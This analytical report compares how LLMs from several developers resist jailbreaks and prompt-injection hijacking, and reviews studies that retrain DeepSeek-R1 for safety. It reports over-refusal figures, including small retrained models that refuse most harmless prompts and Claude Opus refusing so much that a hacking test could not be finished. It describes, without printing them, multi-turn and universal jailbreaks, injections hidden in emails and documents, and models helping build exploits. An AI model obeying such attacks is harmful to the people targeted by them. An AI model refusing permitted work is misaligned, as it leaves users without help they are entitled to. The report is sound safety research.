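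FAR.AI's later test gives some independent support for large differences between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up while Google's and xAI's broke cheaply, and Cisco's flagship models from those four companies fall into the same two pairs. FAR.AI was looking only for universal jailbreaks. A model could withstand all of those and still give in to one conversation in ten, so FAR.AI's strong results for Anthropic and OpenAI do not contradict Cisco's finding that all models fail sometimes. (Cisco has since gained a commercial tie to one of the stronger developers. Chang and Varakantam (2026), in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming*, announced it six months after the study.)

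The blog post's claim about gaps and public emphasis is harder to accept. Cisco does not say how it classified the five developers, and the size of a gap depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, Gemini 3 Pro's gap was two and a half times GPT-5.4's. Pal argues for comparing odds (successes divided by failures) instead, because changes in a model that starts with a low ASR are less visible in percentage points. GPT-5.4's odds of failing rose from 0.028 to 0.33 and Gemini's from 0.22 to 2.75, about twelvefold for both. On that scale, the two models lost about the same amount of resistance, and Gemini started from a worse position. Claude Opus 4.5's odds rose less than sixfold, so Anthropic still does better.

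Google's results are the hardest to explain by a company's overall priorities. In 2025 its Gemma had the lowest multi-turn ASR of the eight open-weight models, which Chang and colleagues attributed to Google's attention to safety. Six months later Gemini 3 Pro had a higher multi-turn ASR than any closed model except Grok with reasoning off. If Gemma's score was mostly due to its size, the two results don't conflict. Otherwise Google must have protected a small free model better than its flagship, and a developer's general statements about safety would be a poor guide to how much effort went into any one model.

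## GLM and Kimi: how two other Chinese developers compare

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models, and Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Both companies are based in Beijing and, like DeepSeek, publish the weights of their most capable models. Because all three companies are Chinese and release their models in much the same way, large differences in their models' safety scores probably have another cause, such as how much work each company put into safeguards.

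GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is about as capable as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which makes the two especially easy to compare. CAISI tested both on seven benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, and GLM-5.2 averaged 82.1% and V4 Pro 81.5%. Z.ai also had a smaller budget than the leading American companies. Its revenue in 2025 was $105 million, although it gained access to more capital when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

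### GLM-5.2 under public attacks

CAISI's hacking test consisted of 30 single messages, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and scored the model on whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the messages.

This way of counting is more favorable to a model than Cisco's in the R1 test, which counted a request as broken if any attack on it worked. Suppose there were 30 requests and each of the 30 jailbreaks worked on only one, a different one each time. The best jailbreak would have a success rate of 1 in 30, or about 3%, but an attacker who tried them all would get an answer to every request. GLM-5.2's result shows that no single public jailbreak in the set worked on most of the requests, but an attacker who tried many of them might still succeed.

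CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained by counting keywords that a detailed answer to each request would include. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a test that measures only compliance could overstate what an attacker gains.

CAISI's hijacking test paired four malicious tasks with three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents), for 12 combinations. For each combination, CAISI picked the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then measured its success on another set, so that a lucky result in the first set could not inflate the score. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is unlikely to be because the model lacked the skill to carry out the malicious tasks, since it was probably the most capable open-weight model available at the time.

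Public attacks are also the easiest for a developer to train against. CAISI therefore used an automated system to write new attacks for each model, although it tested only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Cisco's 2025 study, which used different attacks on an earlier generation of models, also found that far fewer multi-turn attacks succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air than against DeepSeek V3.1. The difference between the two companies' models probably comes from how they are trained, since country of origin, open weights and capability don't explain it.

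Models from Alibaba, another Chinese developer, also resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on three kinds of jailbreak, one of which adapts to the model's answers. Four open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family scored between 98.7 and 99.5, compared with 98.5 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5, 90.2 for GPT-5 and 51.8 for DeepSeek-R1. The smallest of the four, with 9 billion parameters, did about as well as one with 122 billion.

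R1 is a much older model than Qwen3.5, and part of the gap may reflect industry-wide progress between the two releases. Qwen3.5's result is also very different from Cisco's, in which 86% of multi-turn attacks succeeded against Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-32B. Either Alibaba improved its safety training or Qwen3.5 resists the particular attacks in *aiXamine* well. Either way, a Chinese open-weight model can match the best American models on at least one jailbreak test.

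### Why GLM-5.2 also did badly

GLM-5.2 did much worse when CAISI asked it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. It refused none of the 10 tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model works as an agent for up to 300 turns and tries to turn a known flaw into the most powerful attack it can. With only 10 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate runs from 0 to 31%, so it might refuse some tasks of this kind, but probably not most.

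These results are compatible because the hacking requests stated a malicious purpose and the exploit tasks did not. A security engineer may have a good reason to build an exploit, such as finding out how urgently a flaw needs fixing. A model that refuses requests that show signs of bad intent will refuse the hacking requests and accept the exploit tasks. An attacker can use such a model without a jailbreak by not mentioning their intent.

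CAISI uses the term "coverage" for the range of requests that a model's safeguards block, and "robustness" for how well those safeguards hold up under attack. GLM-5.2's safeguards against hacking were moderately robust but had narrow coverage. A test made up only of openly malicious requests measures little of a model's coverage, and a developer that trains on similar requests can score well on it without making the model much harder to misuse.

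In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models and gave more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the answers may have contained mistakes. Jailbreaks added little and often made the answers less detailed.

The nonprofit SaferAI found even fewer refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. Anthropic's wider safeguards would presumably also hinder Opus users doing legitimate security work.

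A lack of refusals matters more when a model is skilled. The UK AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, which put it only four months behind one of Anthropic's strongest models. CAISI's results do not show whether Z.ai decided that help with security work was worth the risk or did not train the model on such tasks at all.

### System-level safeguards in the comparisons

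In its tests of refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking, CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on and added none to the Chinese models. For its capability tests, it turned the American models' filters off so that refusals would not lower their scores. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also measured the American models with their filters off.

| Test | System-level safeguards on US models | What the comparison with Chinese models measures |
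|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2: capability | Off | Skill |
| GLM-5.2: refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking | On | Complete US products against Chinese models alone |
| Kimi K3: hacking skill | Off | Skill only, with no comparison of safeguards |

The arrangement affects the findings that GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than the American models, was easier to hijack with newly written attacks, and was more willing to develop exploits. In each case, the American models had filters that could block what the models themselves would have allowed. Filters can make a very large difference, as DeepSeek's did for R1. CAISI's results therefore do not show whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, if their filters were removed, would refuse more than GLM-5.2.

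The comparisons among GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 do not have this problem because none had an added filter. They are better evidence of how well each company trained its model to refuse, while the comparisons with American models are more useful for judging how much help a person could get from each product in its usual form.

CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because someone who has the weights can remove the refusals without a jailbreak.

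The best way to measure a filter's effect is to run the same model with and without it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close to this. It compared Moonshot's own service, with the filter active and reasoning on, with a copy of the official weights on a different host, with no filter and reasoning off. A difference between the two could therefore come from either the filter or reasoning. In Cisco's test of Grok 4.1 Fast, switching reasoning on alone halved the success of multi-turn attacks.

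### Kimi from K2 to K3

CAISI first evaluated a Kimi model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025. It was then the most capable Chinese model, but only slightly ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, averaging 73% to DeepSeek's 68% on the same eight benchmarks. In Chinese, it went along with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. In English, it went along with 7%. CAISI published findings on capability and censorship but not on harmful requests, so its evaluation provides no baseline for judging Moonshot's later safety work.

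On *RefusalBench*, the 2026 model Kimi K2.6 readily refused prompts, even harmless ones. The cloud company Ubicloud compared four models on well-known public safety benchmarks and found Kimi effectively tied with Claude, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro averaged 79 out of 100, roughly 15 points lower. None of the ready-made jailbreaks in one public collection worked on Kimi. Yet CAISI judged K2.6 potentially less robust than GLM-5.2. The attacks used may explain the difference, since developers have had years to train against the best-known public ones.

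In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested its hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the 41 tasks of ExploitBench and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

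| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work. It completed the whole network attack in one of 10 tries, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. One success in 10 gives a very imprecise success rate (the exact 95% interval is 0.3–45%), but it shows that K3 could sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a way through.

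K3's failure to refuse is a concern even though the testers were authorised and the network was not real, because a model usually cannot check either of those things and a criminal could describe a real network as an exercise. CAISI found the same gap in coverage in GLM-5.2. Z.ai and Moonshot had both trained models that refused openly harmful requests, but their models helped with hacking when it was presented as a technical task.

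K3's lack of skill limited it as a hacking tool, and Moonshot may not have planned that limit. The Decoder suggests that it was a side effect of distillation. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's safeguards limited K3's hacking ability more than Moonshot's did. The explanation remains speculation, and Moonshot soon showed with K3's successor that it could produce the missing skill itself.

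### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, using reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot also announced that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although the company had not set out to teach it hacking.

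Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared this version with one trained on all the data. In Moonshot's internal test, the model receives the source code of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to gain control of the program. The version trained on all the data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the version trained without the security data.

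How large this reduction looks depends on the baseline. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the original K3 solved only 33%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal took away 9.5 of those, or

9.5 / 57.5 ≈ 0.17,

about a sixth of the improvement. K3.1 Pro is still a far better hacker than the model it replaced.

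A likely reason is that building an exploit is mostly ordinary programming: reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails, and testing one idea after another. Moonshot kept all the training in those skills. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training.

Removing training data protects differently from training a model to refuse, which leaves the skill in place for a jailbreak to bring out. If a model never learned a skill, no prompt can bring it out, even after the developer publishes the weights. That makes data removal attractive for open-weight models, although someone with enough hacking data could train the skill back in. Removing the data also takes the skill away from people who would use it for defence.

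K3.1 Pro is an awkward case for the question of whether safety follows effort or capability. Safety tuning can in principle make a model harder to misuse without reducing its useful abilities, but data removal works by making the model less capable in one area. The comparison of the two versions is good evidence that Moonshot deliberately acted to reduce harm, but it doesn't show how well the model refuses harmful requests.

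Moonshot justified K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking skill by saying that the model was less skilled at hacking than competitors' closed models that had been public for at least three months. It wrote that it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It also argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that gets little attention.

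This standard becomes looser every time a competitor releases a stronger model. It also compares only skill, even though a closed model comes with filters and a developer who can ban a user or withdraw the model. An open-weight model could therefore be more useful to a criminal even if it is slightly less skilled. Maier adds that outsiders cannot check the comparison because the test is Moonshot's own.

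The Chinese government may have given Moonshot another reason for caution. About a week before the announcement, it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have trained the model before the proposal came out, but it could have expected such rules.

In November, FAR.AI published an independent test of K3.1 Pro's refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers used the same short jailbreak for every request. The Resilience Gap is therefore about 99 points, almost the same as FAR.AI found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

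The jailbreak worked in every area that FAR.AI tested, including hacking. Moonshot's data removal had made K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at hacking but did not make it reliably refuse to help. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better in CAISI's test, but FAR.AI's jailbreaks may be stronger than the public ones CAISI used, so GLM-5.2 might also have failed against them.

### What Z.ai and Moonshot disclose

Z.ai's and xAI's safety reporting was a poor guide to how well their models resisted attack. Z.ai published no results of its own on hacking skill, agent hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, yet the model was probably the hardest to hijack of the open-weight models that CAISI tested. xAI released Grok 4.5 with a safety document, but the model was easy to jailbreak.

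Z.ai disclosed more about GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai held back the weights because of the risk and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also added safeguards to reject malicious requests and published a list of 2,436 flaws it had identified in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds.

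The restrictions address the gap CAISI found in GLM-5.2 a month earlier by limiting who can use the model to build exploits. But they will stop working once Z.ai publishes the weights, and its announcement does not show how robust the model's built-in safeguards are. Z.ai disclosed more about how it made the model capable. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how the company used AI agents to build practice tasks, checked that the tasks were solvable, and tried to stop the model from earning rewards by cheating.

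Moonshot released K3's weights with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Moonshot's before-and-after figures for K3.1 Pro are more informative than most developers' safety claims because they quantify the effect of a specific measure, which was small. But they were a poor guide to how K3.1 Pro would do in FAR.AI's test, because they concern what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do. Neither Moonshot nor GLM's developer has published what it spends on safety training.

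Official Chinese tests could fill some of these gaps, but little of the detail is public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a July 2025 assessment by CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government. The assessment covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It left most of the results anonymous, so outsiders cannot use them to compare the three companies.

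## Adding safety training to DeepSeek-R1 after its release

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1's weights and train the model further. This allows a cleaner test of safety training than comparing developers, which always leaves other explanations open. In 2025, several groups outside DeepSeek trained R1, or one of the smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from it, on examples of safe answers and measured its safety and reasoning before and after. Because both measurements start from the same model, a large change almost certainly comes from the added training.

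The first of these studies appeared within weeks of Cisco's test, in which R1 answered all 50 harmful requests. Most of the studies used distilled models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, which need far less hardware than the full R1.

### How RealSafe-R1 learned to refuse

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request in its chain of thought and then answered anyway. When someone asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, R1 considered the legal problems but still gave advice. The team concluded that R1 could already recognise many harmful requests but had not learned how to respond to them.

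They therefore used R1 to write the training examples. They collected harmful requests from two public datasets, gave them to R1, and told it to look for illegal or unethical risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. They had also tried giving R1 detailed safety policies, but it sometimes got around them by reasoning that a request belonged in a less restricted category. After discarding every answer that lacked an explicit refusal, they had 10,000 examples with direct requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks.

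The team then used supervised fine-tuning to train five distilled models to reproduce R1's reasoning and refusals. Each model went through the examples once, on Nvidia A800 chips.

The main safety test used 313 harmful requests, presented directly and under two attacks, one in which another AI model rewrites the request and one that rewords it persuasively. Scores run from 0 for no compliance to 1 for full compliance. Another test used 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. The last column of the table is a simple average of scores on two mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one coding benchmark.

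| Parameters | Direct requests | Rewriting attack | Persuasion attack | Safe prompts answered in full | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.01 | 78% → 18% | 40.8 → 38.8 |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.58 → 0.02 | 90% → 10% | 59.5 → 58.5 |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 91% → 57% | 55.4 → 54.6 |
| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 94% → 75% | 68.0 → 69.1 |
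| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 0.61 → 0.10 | 94% → 79% | 71.0 → 69.9 |

Safety scores improved greatly at every model size, but the models also refused more harmless prompts. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call this increase "slight", but one 7-billion-parameter model went from answering 90% of safe prompts to answering 10%. Even the largest model refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?"

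*RefusalBench* separates good judgement from general caution by subtracting the share of harmless prompts a model refuses from the share of dangerous ones it refuses. The same calculation on XSTest's prompts gives a difference that rose from 22 to 62 for the largest model but fell from 27 to 9 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The three larger models had learned to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, while the two smallest had mostly learned to refuse. The team suspects that a lack of harmless examples in the training data caused this.

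The safety training probably weakened the models' reasoning slightly. Leaving out TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, average capability fell by 1 or 2 points at four of the five model sizes. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report a rise at four of the five sizes, but their average includes TruthfulQA, on which all the retrained models improved. Coding scores fell at all five sizes, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. If the training had no effect on coding and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall about 3% of the time (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03).

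### Three other recipes

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a distilled R1 model with 70 billion parameters answer 50,000 prompts five times each. They kept about 40,000 prompts for which an automatic judge rated all five answers safe, and trained two smaller models on one answer per prompt. More than half of the prompts were harmless. The same judge scored the final results, which may have made them look better than they were.

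For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the same models on the same prompts with safe GPT-3.5 answers that contained no chain of thought. These copies became much safer than the ones trained on SafeChain, but much worse at some kinds of coding.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used only 1,000 training examples. They started with 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 41,000. They then gave R1 each remaining request along with a written safety policy and had it answer. GPT-4o graded the answers, and they kept only those with full marks for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. From the 2,368 that remained, they chose a varied set of 1,000.

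Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on the examples selected from 41,000 candidates took 45 minutes on eight mid-range chips, not counting the computing used to generate and grade the candidates. Across five model sizes, the average share of safe answers rose by 28 to 55 percentage points, and reasoning scores changed by between −3.0 and +1.3 points.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. Its safety average was 71%, compared with 93% after training on 1,000 examples of their own, so the quality of the examples evidently mattered more than their number.

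In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger loss of reasoning ability. They retrained three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each, including one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They trained one version of each model on 1,000 stock refusals, in which the entire chain of thought was a single sentence saying that the model should not answer, and another version on 1,000 SafeChain examples.

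| Study and examples | Parameters | Number of examples | Computing | Safe answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, SafeChain | 7 billion | 40,000 | Four A100 chips | 49.6% → 61.2% | 39.3% → 39.6% (coding) |
| Same study, GPT-3.5 answers | 7 billion | 40,000 | Four A100 chips | 49.6% → 96.8% | 39.3% → 14.5% (coding) |
| Wang and colleagues, STAR-1 | 32 billion | 1,000 | Not stated for this size | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8% → 76.1% (five benchmarks) |
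| Huang and colleagues, stock refusals | 32 billion | 1,000 | About 10 minutes on eight H200 chips | 49.3% → 93.7% | 55.6% → 40.4% (science) |
| Same study, SafeChain | 32 billion | 1,000 | About 15 minutes on eight H200 chips | 49.3% → 57.9% | 55.6% → 54.6% (science) |

All the models in the table are distilled from R1, but Huang and colleagues measured training times on a different model of the same size. The studies used different safety tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

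### Why the estimates of the cost differ

Researchers call the loss of reasoning a "safety tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it by comparing a model's reasoning score J before and after safety training:

safety tax = J(before) − J(after), or zero if the score did not fall.

By this measure, DeepSeek's distilled model lost 15 points after training on stock refusals, while a model of the same size lost none after training on STAR-1's examples. The drop was larger for the main model Huang and colleagues tested, s1.1, which researchers outside DeepSeek had built. Its average score on three benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its parent model had scored before any reasoning training.

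The style of the training examples explains much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used identical prompts and varied only the answers. Training on the short GPT-3.5 answers cut the coding score by almost two thirds, while training on the SafeChain answers left it unchanged. A likely reason is that training on thousands of answers without reasoning teaches a model to skip reasoning, even on problems that need it.

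Using examples that resemble what the model would write anyway may also help. SafeChain's answers came from a distilled R1 model, and in Huang and colleagues' study, training on them lowered the science score of DeepSeek's distilled model by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, compared with 7 and 8 points for the other two models. This is weak evidence, though, because one of those two, s1.1, had also learned from R1's reasoning. DeepSeek's model also gained little safety from the examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on the idea of better-matched examples. It also cites earlier work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and capability, so short examples are not always harmful.

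Huang and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times that of *RealSafe-R1* and five times that of *STAR-1*. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. None of these studies varied it alone, so it is unclear how much of the loss the higher rate caused.

Harmless examples are a weaker explanation. Their absence may be why Huang and colleagues, who used only the harmful prompts from SafeChain, found a loss where Jiang and colleagues had found almost none. But RealSafe-R1's examples were also all harmful requests, and its models lost little. Harmless examples appear to do more to prevent excessive refusals. When Wang and colleagues added 915 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the share of safe borderline prompts their models answered rose from 69% to 78%, but the average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

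Small losses in capability are hard to measure. After SafeChain training, one of Jiang and colleagues' models rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on a mathematics competition, and the other fell from 40.0% to 33.3%. The safety examples are unlikely to have taught the first model that much mathematics. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 percentage points.

On balance, the large losses come from crude examples, perhaps made worse by aggressive training, and are avoidable. A loss of a point or two is probably harder to avoid, especially in coding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that better methods reduce these losses without quite eliminating them. One newer method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Another, *SAVeR²*, combines a warm-up on safety reasoning with reinforcement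 learning on moderately difficult examples.

How much reasoning ability a model loses to safety training affects how to interpret its developer's priorities. A company that expected to lose 30 points on reasoning tests would have a good reason to keep safety training light, but an expected loss of one or two points would be a weak reason. Excessive refusals would be a better one, since even RealSafe-R1's largest model refused about a fifth of safe prompts.

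### Retraining the full-size R1

Two Chinese groups retrained the full R1, and both called the result DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The first, a team at the telecommunications company China Unicom, trained R1 and six distilled models on about 50,000 examples, including ordinary reasoning problems to protect the models' abilities (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*).

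The full R1 became 20 percentage points more accurate at identifying risky content in a Chinese multiple-choice test, and refused 13 points more of the risky questions. Its science score fell by 1.8 points. Coding fell in all seven models, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, which matches the pattern in RealSafe-R1. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. (The paper's text gives this as a rise of 18 points, but its table shows 8.)

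Some of China Unicom's safety gain was on political topics. Among the 31 kinds of risk in the multiple-choice test, the full R1 improved most on "inciting separatism", by 72 points. The test was also entirely in Chinese and did not focus on jailbreaks, so it provides little evidence about whether the retrained model would have done better against Cisco's attack.

The second model named DeepSeek-R1-Safe came from Zhejiang University and the technology company Huawei in September 2025, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. The project's documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, describes supervised training on safety reasoning in Chinese and English, followed by reinforcement learning, but does not give the number of examples. Reuters' *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that the training used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

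According to Huawei, the model blocked nearly 100% of ordinary harmful requests but only 40% of those disguised by role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. This Resilience Gap of almost 60 points is smaller than V4 Pro's but still large. The model's overall defence score was 83%, which Huawei said was 8% to 15% higher than the scores of the original R1 and a model from Alibaba. If those are percentage points, the original R1 scored between 68% and 75%, so the overall improvement was modest. The reported figures include no separate score for the original R1 on disguised requests.

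Huawei reported a performance loss of under 1%. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules*, says this figure covers knowledge, mathematics and writing about hypothetical situations. Coding is not listed, though the other studies found losses there most consistently. The safety scores cover politically sensitive subjects as well as crime and toxic speech, so they do not show how much better the model became at refusing dangerous requests.

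### Attacks that the training did not cover

Training a model to refuse on a fixed set of examples protects it only partly against new attacks. *HauntAttack* (2025) tested RealSafe-R1 models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Two known attacks stopped working altogether on the 8-billion-parameter model. A new attack, which builds the harmful request into a reasoning problem, succeeded 82% to 90% of the time before the safety training and 11% to 44% of the time afterwards. The training helped against an attack it had not included, though some of that protection may have come from the models' general readiness to refuse.

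Results against other attacks vary. In *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (2026), *RealSafe-R1* and *STAR-1* models largely withstood a simple one-message attack that worked on mainstream reasoning models. But *AdvChain* (2025) found conventionally safety-trained reasoning models "highly fragile" against an adaptive attack on the chain of thought.

Adaptive attackers can also undo some of the gains from newer training methods. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a method in which models learn from text they generate themselves. On a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters, an attack that keeps searching for a working prompt was more successful after the training than before. Human-written jailbreaks also succeeded more often on average against both distilled R1 models in the study, although the smaller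 model had fewer requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

DeepSeek apparently did not train its later models against some attacks that were already public. Struppek and colleagues found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

### From distilled models back to R1

The distilled models are imperfect stand-ins for R1 because they started out less safe and had much more room to improve. Jiang and colleagues found that, before any retraining, the full R1 answered 85% of direct requests safely, compared with 51% for the 32-billion-parameter distilled version.

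Some of their weakness may have come from distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study of 32 models, concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. The China Unicom team compared six distilled models with the Qwen and Llama models it identified as their starting points, which Wu and colleagues did not do. After distillation, four of the six were worse at identifying risky content, but the average share of harmful answers fell from 5.6% to 3.1%.

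Jiang and colleagues list five of the six starting models in that comparison as versions of Qwen and Llama that had not been tuned to follow instructions, so DeepSeek could not have damaged refusals learned in that tuning. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After distillation, its accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 87% to 83%, but it refused slightly more risky questions and gave half as many harmful answers. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that distillation from R1 damages existing safeguards.

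There is better evidence that reasoning was part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues made the distilled models skip their chain of thought, with no extra training. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers rose from 51% to almost 100% on direct requests, and from 57% to 99% on a set of jailbreaks. The model could evidently already refuse, but did so less often when it reasoned first. This supports the training-method hypothesis for the distilled models, though the team did not test the full R1 this way.

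Reasoning had the opposite effect on Grok 4.1 Fast, which resisted attacks better with it switched on. Reasoning may help once a model has learned to think about safety while reasoning, which would explain both results. When Wang and colleagues removed the chain of thought from their examples, the 7-billion-parameter model they retrained averaged 79% on safety instead of 93%.

The retraining studies show that modest effort can raise a safety score, but they don't show that R1 originally failed because DeepSeek made too little effort. DeepSeek had about a hundred times as many safety-labelled prompts for R1 as STAR-1 has examples, so a shortage of safety data is a poor explanation for the failure.

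How DeepSeek used the data is a more likely explanation. It applied its safety reward only near the end of training. Its description of that stage mentions no jailbreak examples, whereas a third of RealSafe-R1's examples were jailbreaks. Training the full R1 on those examples and then repeating Cisco's attack would test this much more directly than the experiments on distilled models.

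## Whether capability predicts resistance to attack across many models

The retraining experiments on R1 show how added safety training affects one particular model. The capability hypothesis is about models in general, so researchers have tested it by measuring how closely capability and resistance to attack are correlated across many models. The correlation is weak, which counts against capability as the main explanation of safety scores. The main explanation is harder to identify because none of these studies measured safety effort.

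### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues raised the question in 2024. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of capability, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across the models. This measure accounted for 71% of the variation in the 12 scores, so a model that was good at one kind of task was usually good at the others. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each of a range of safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

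| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
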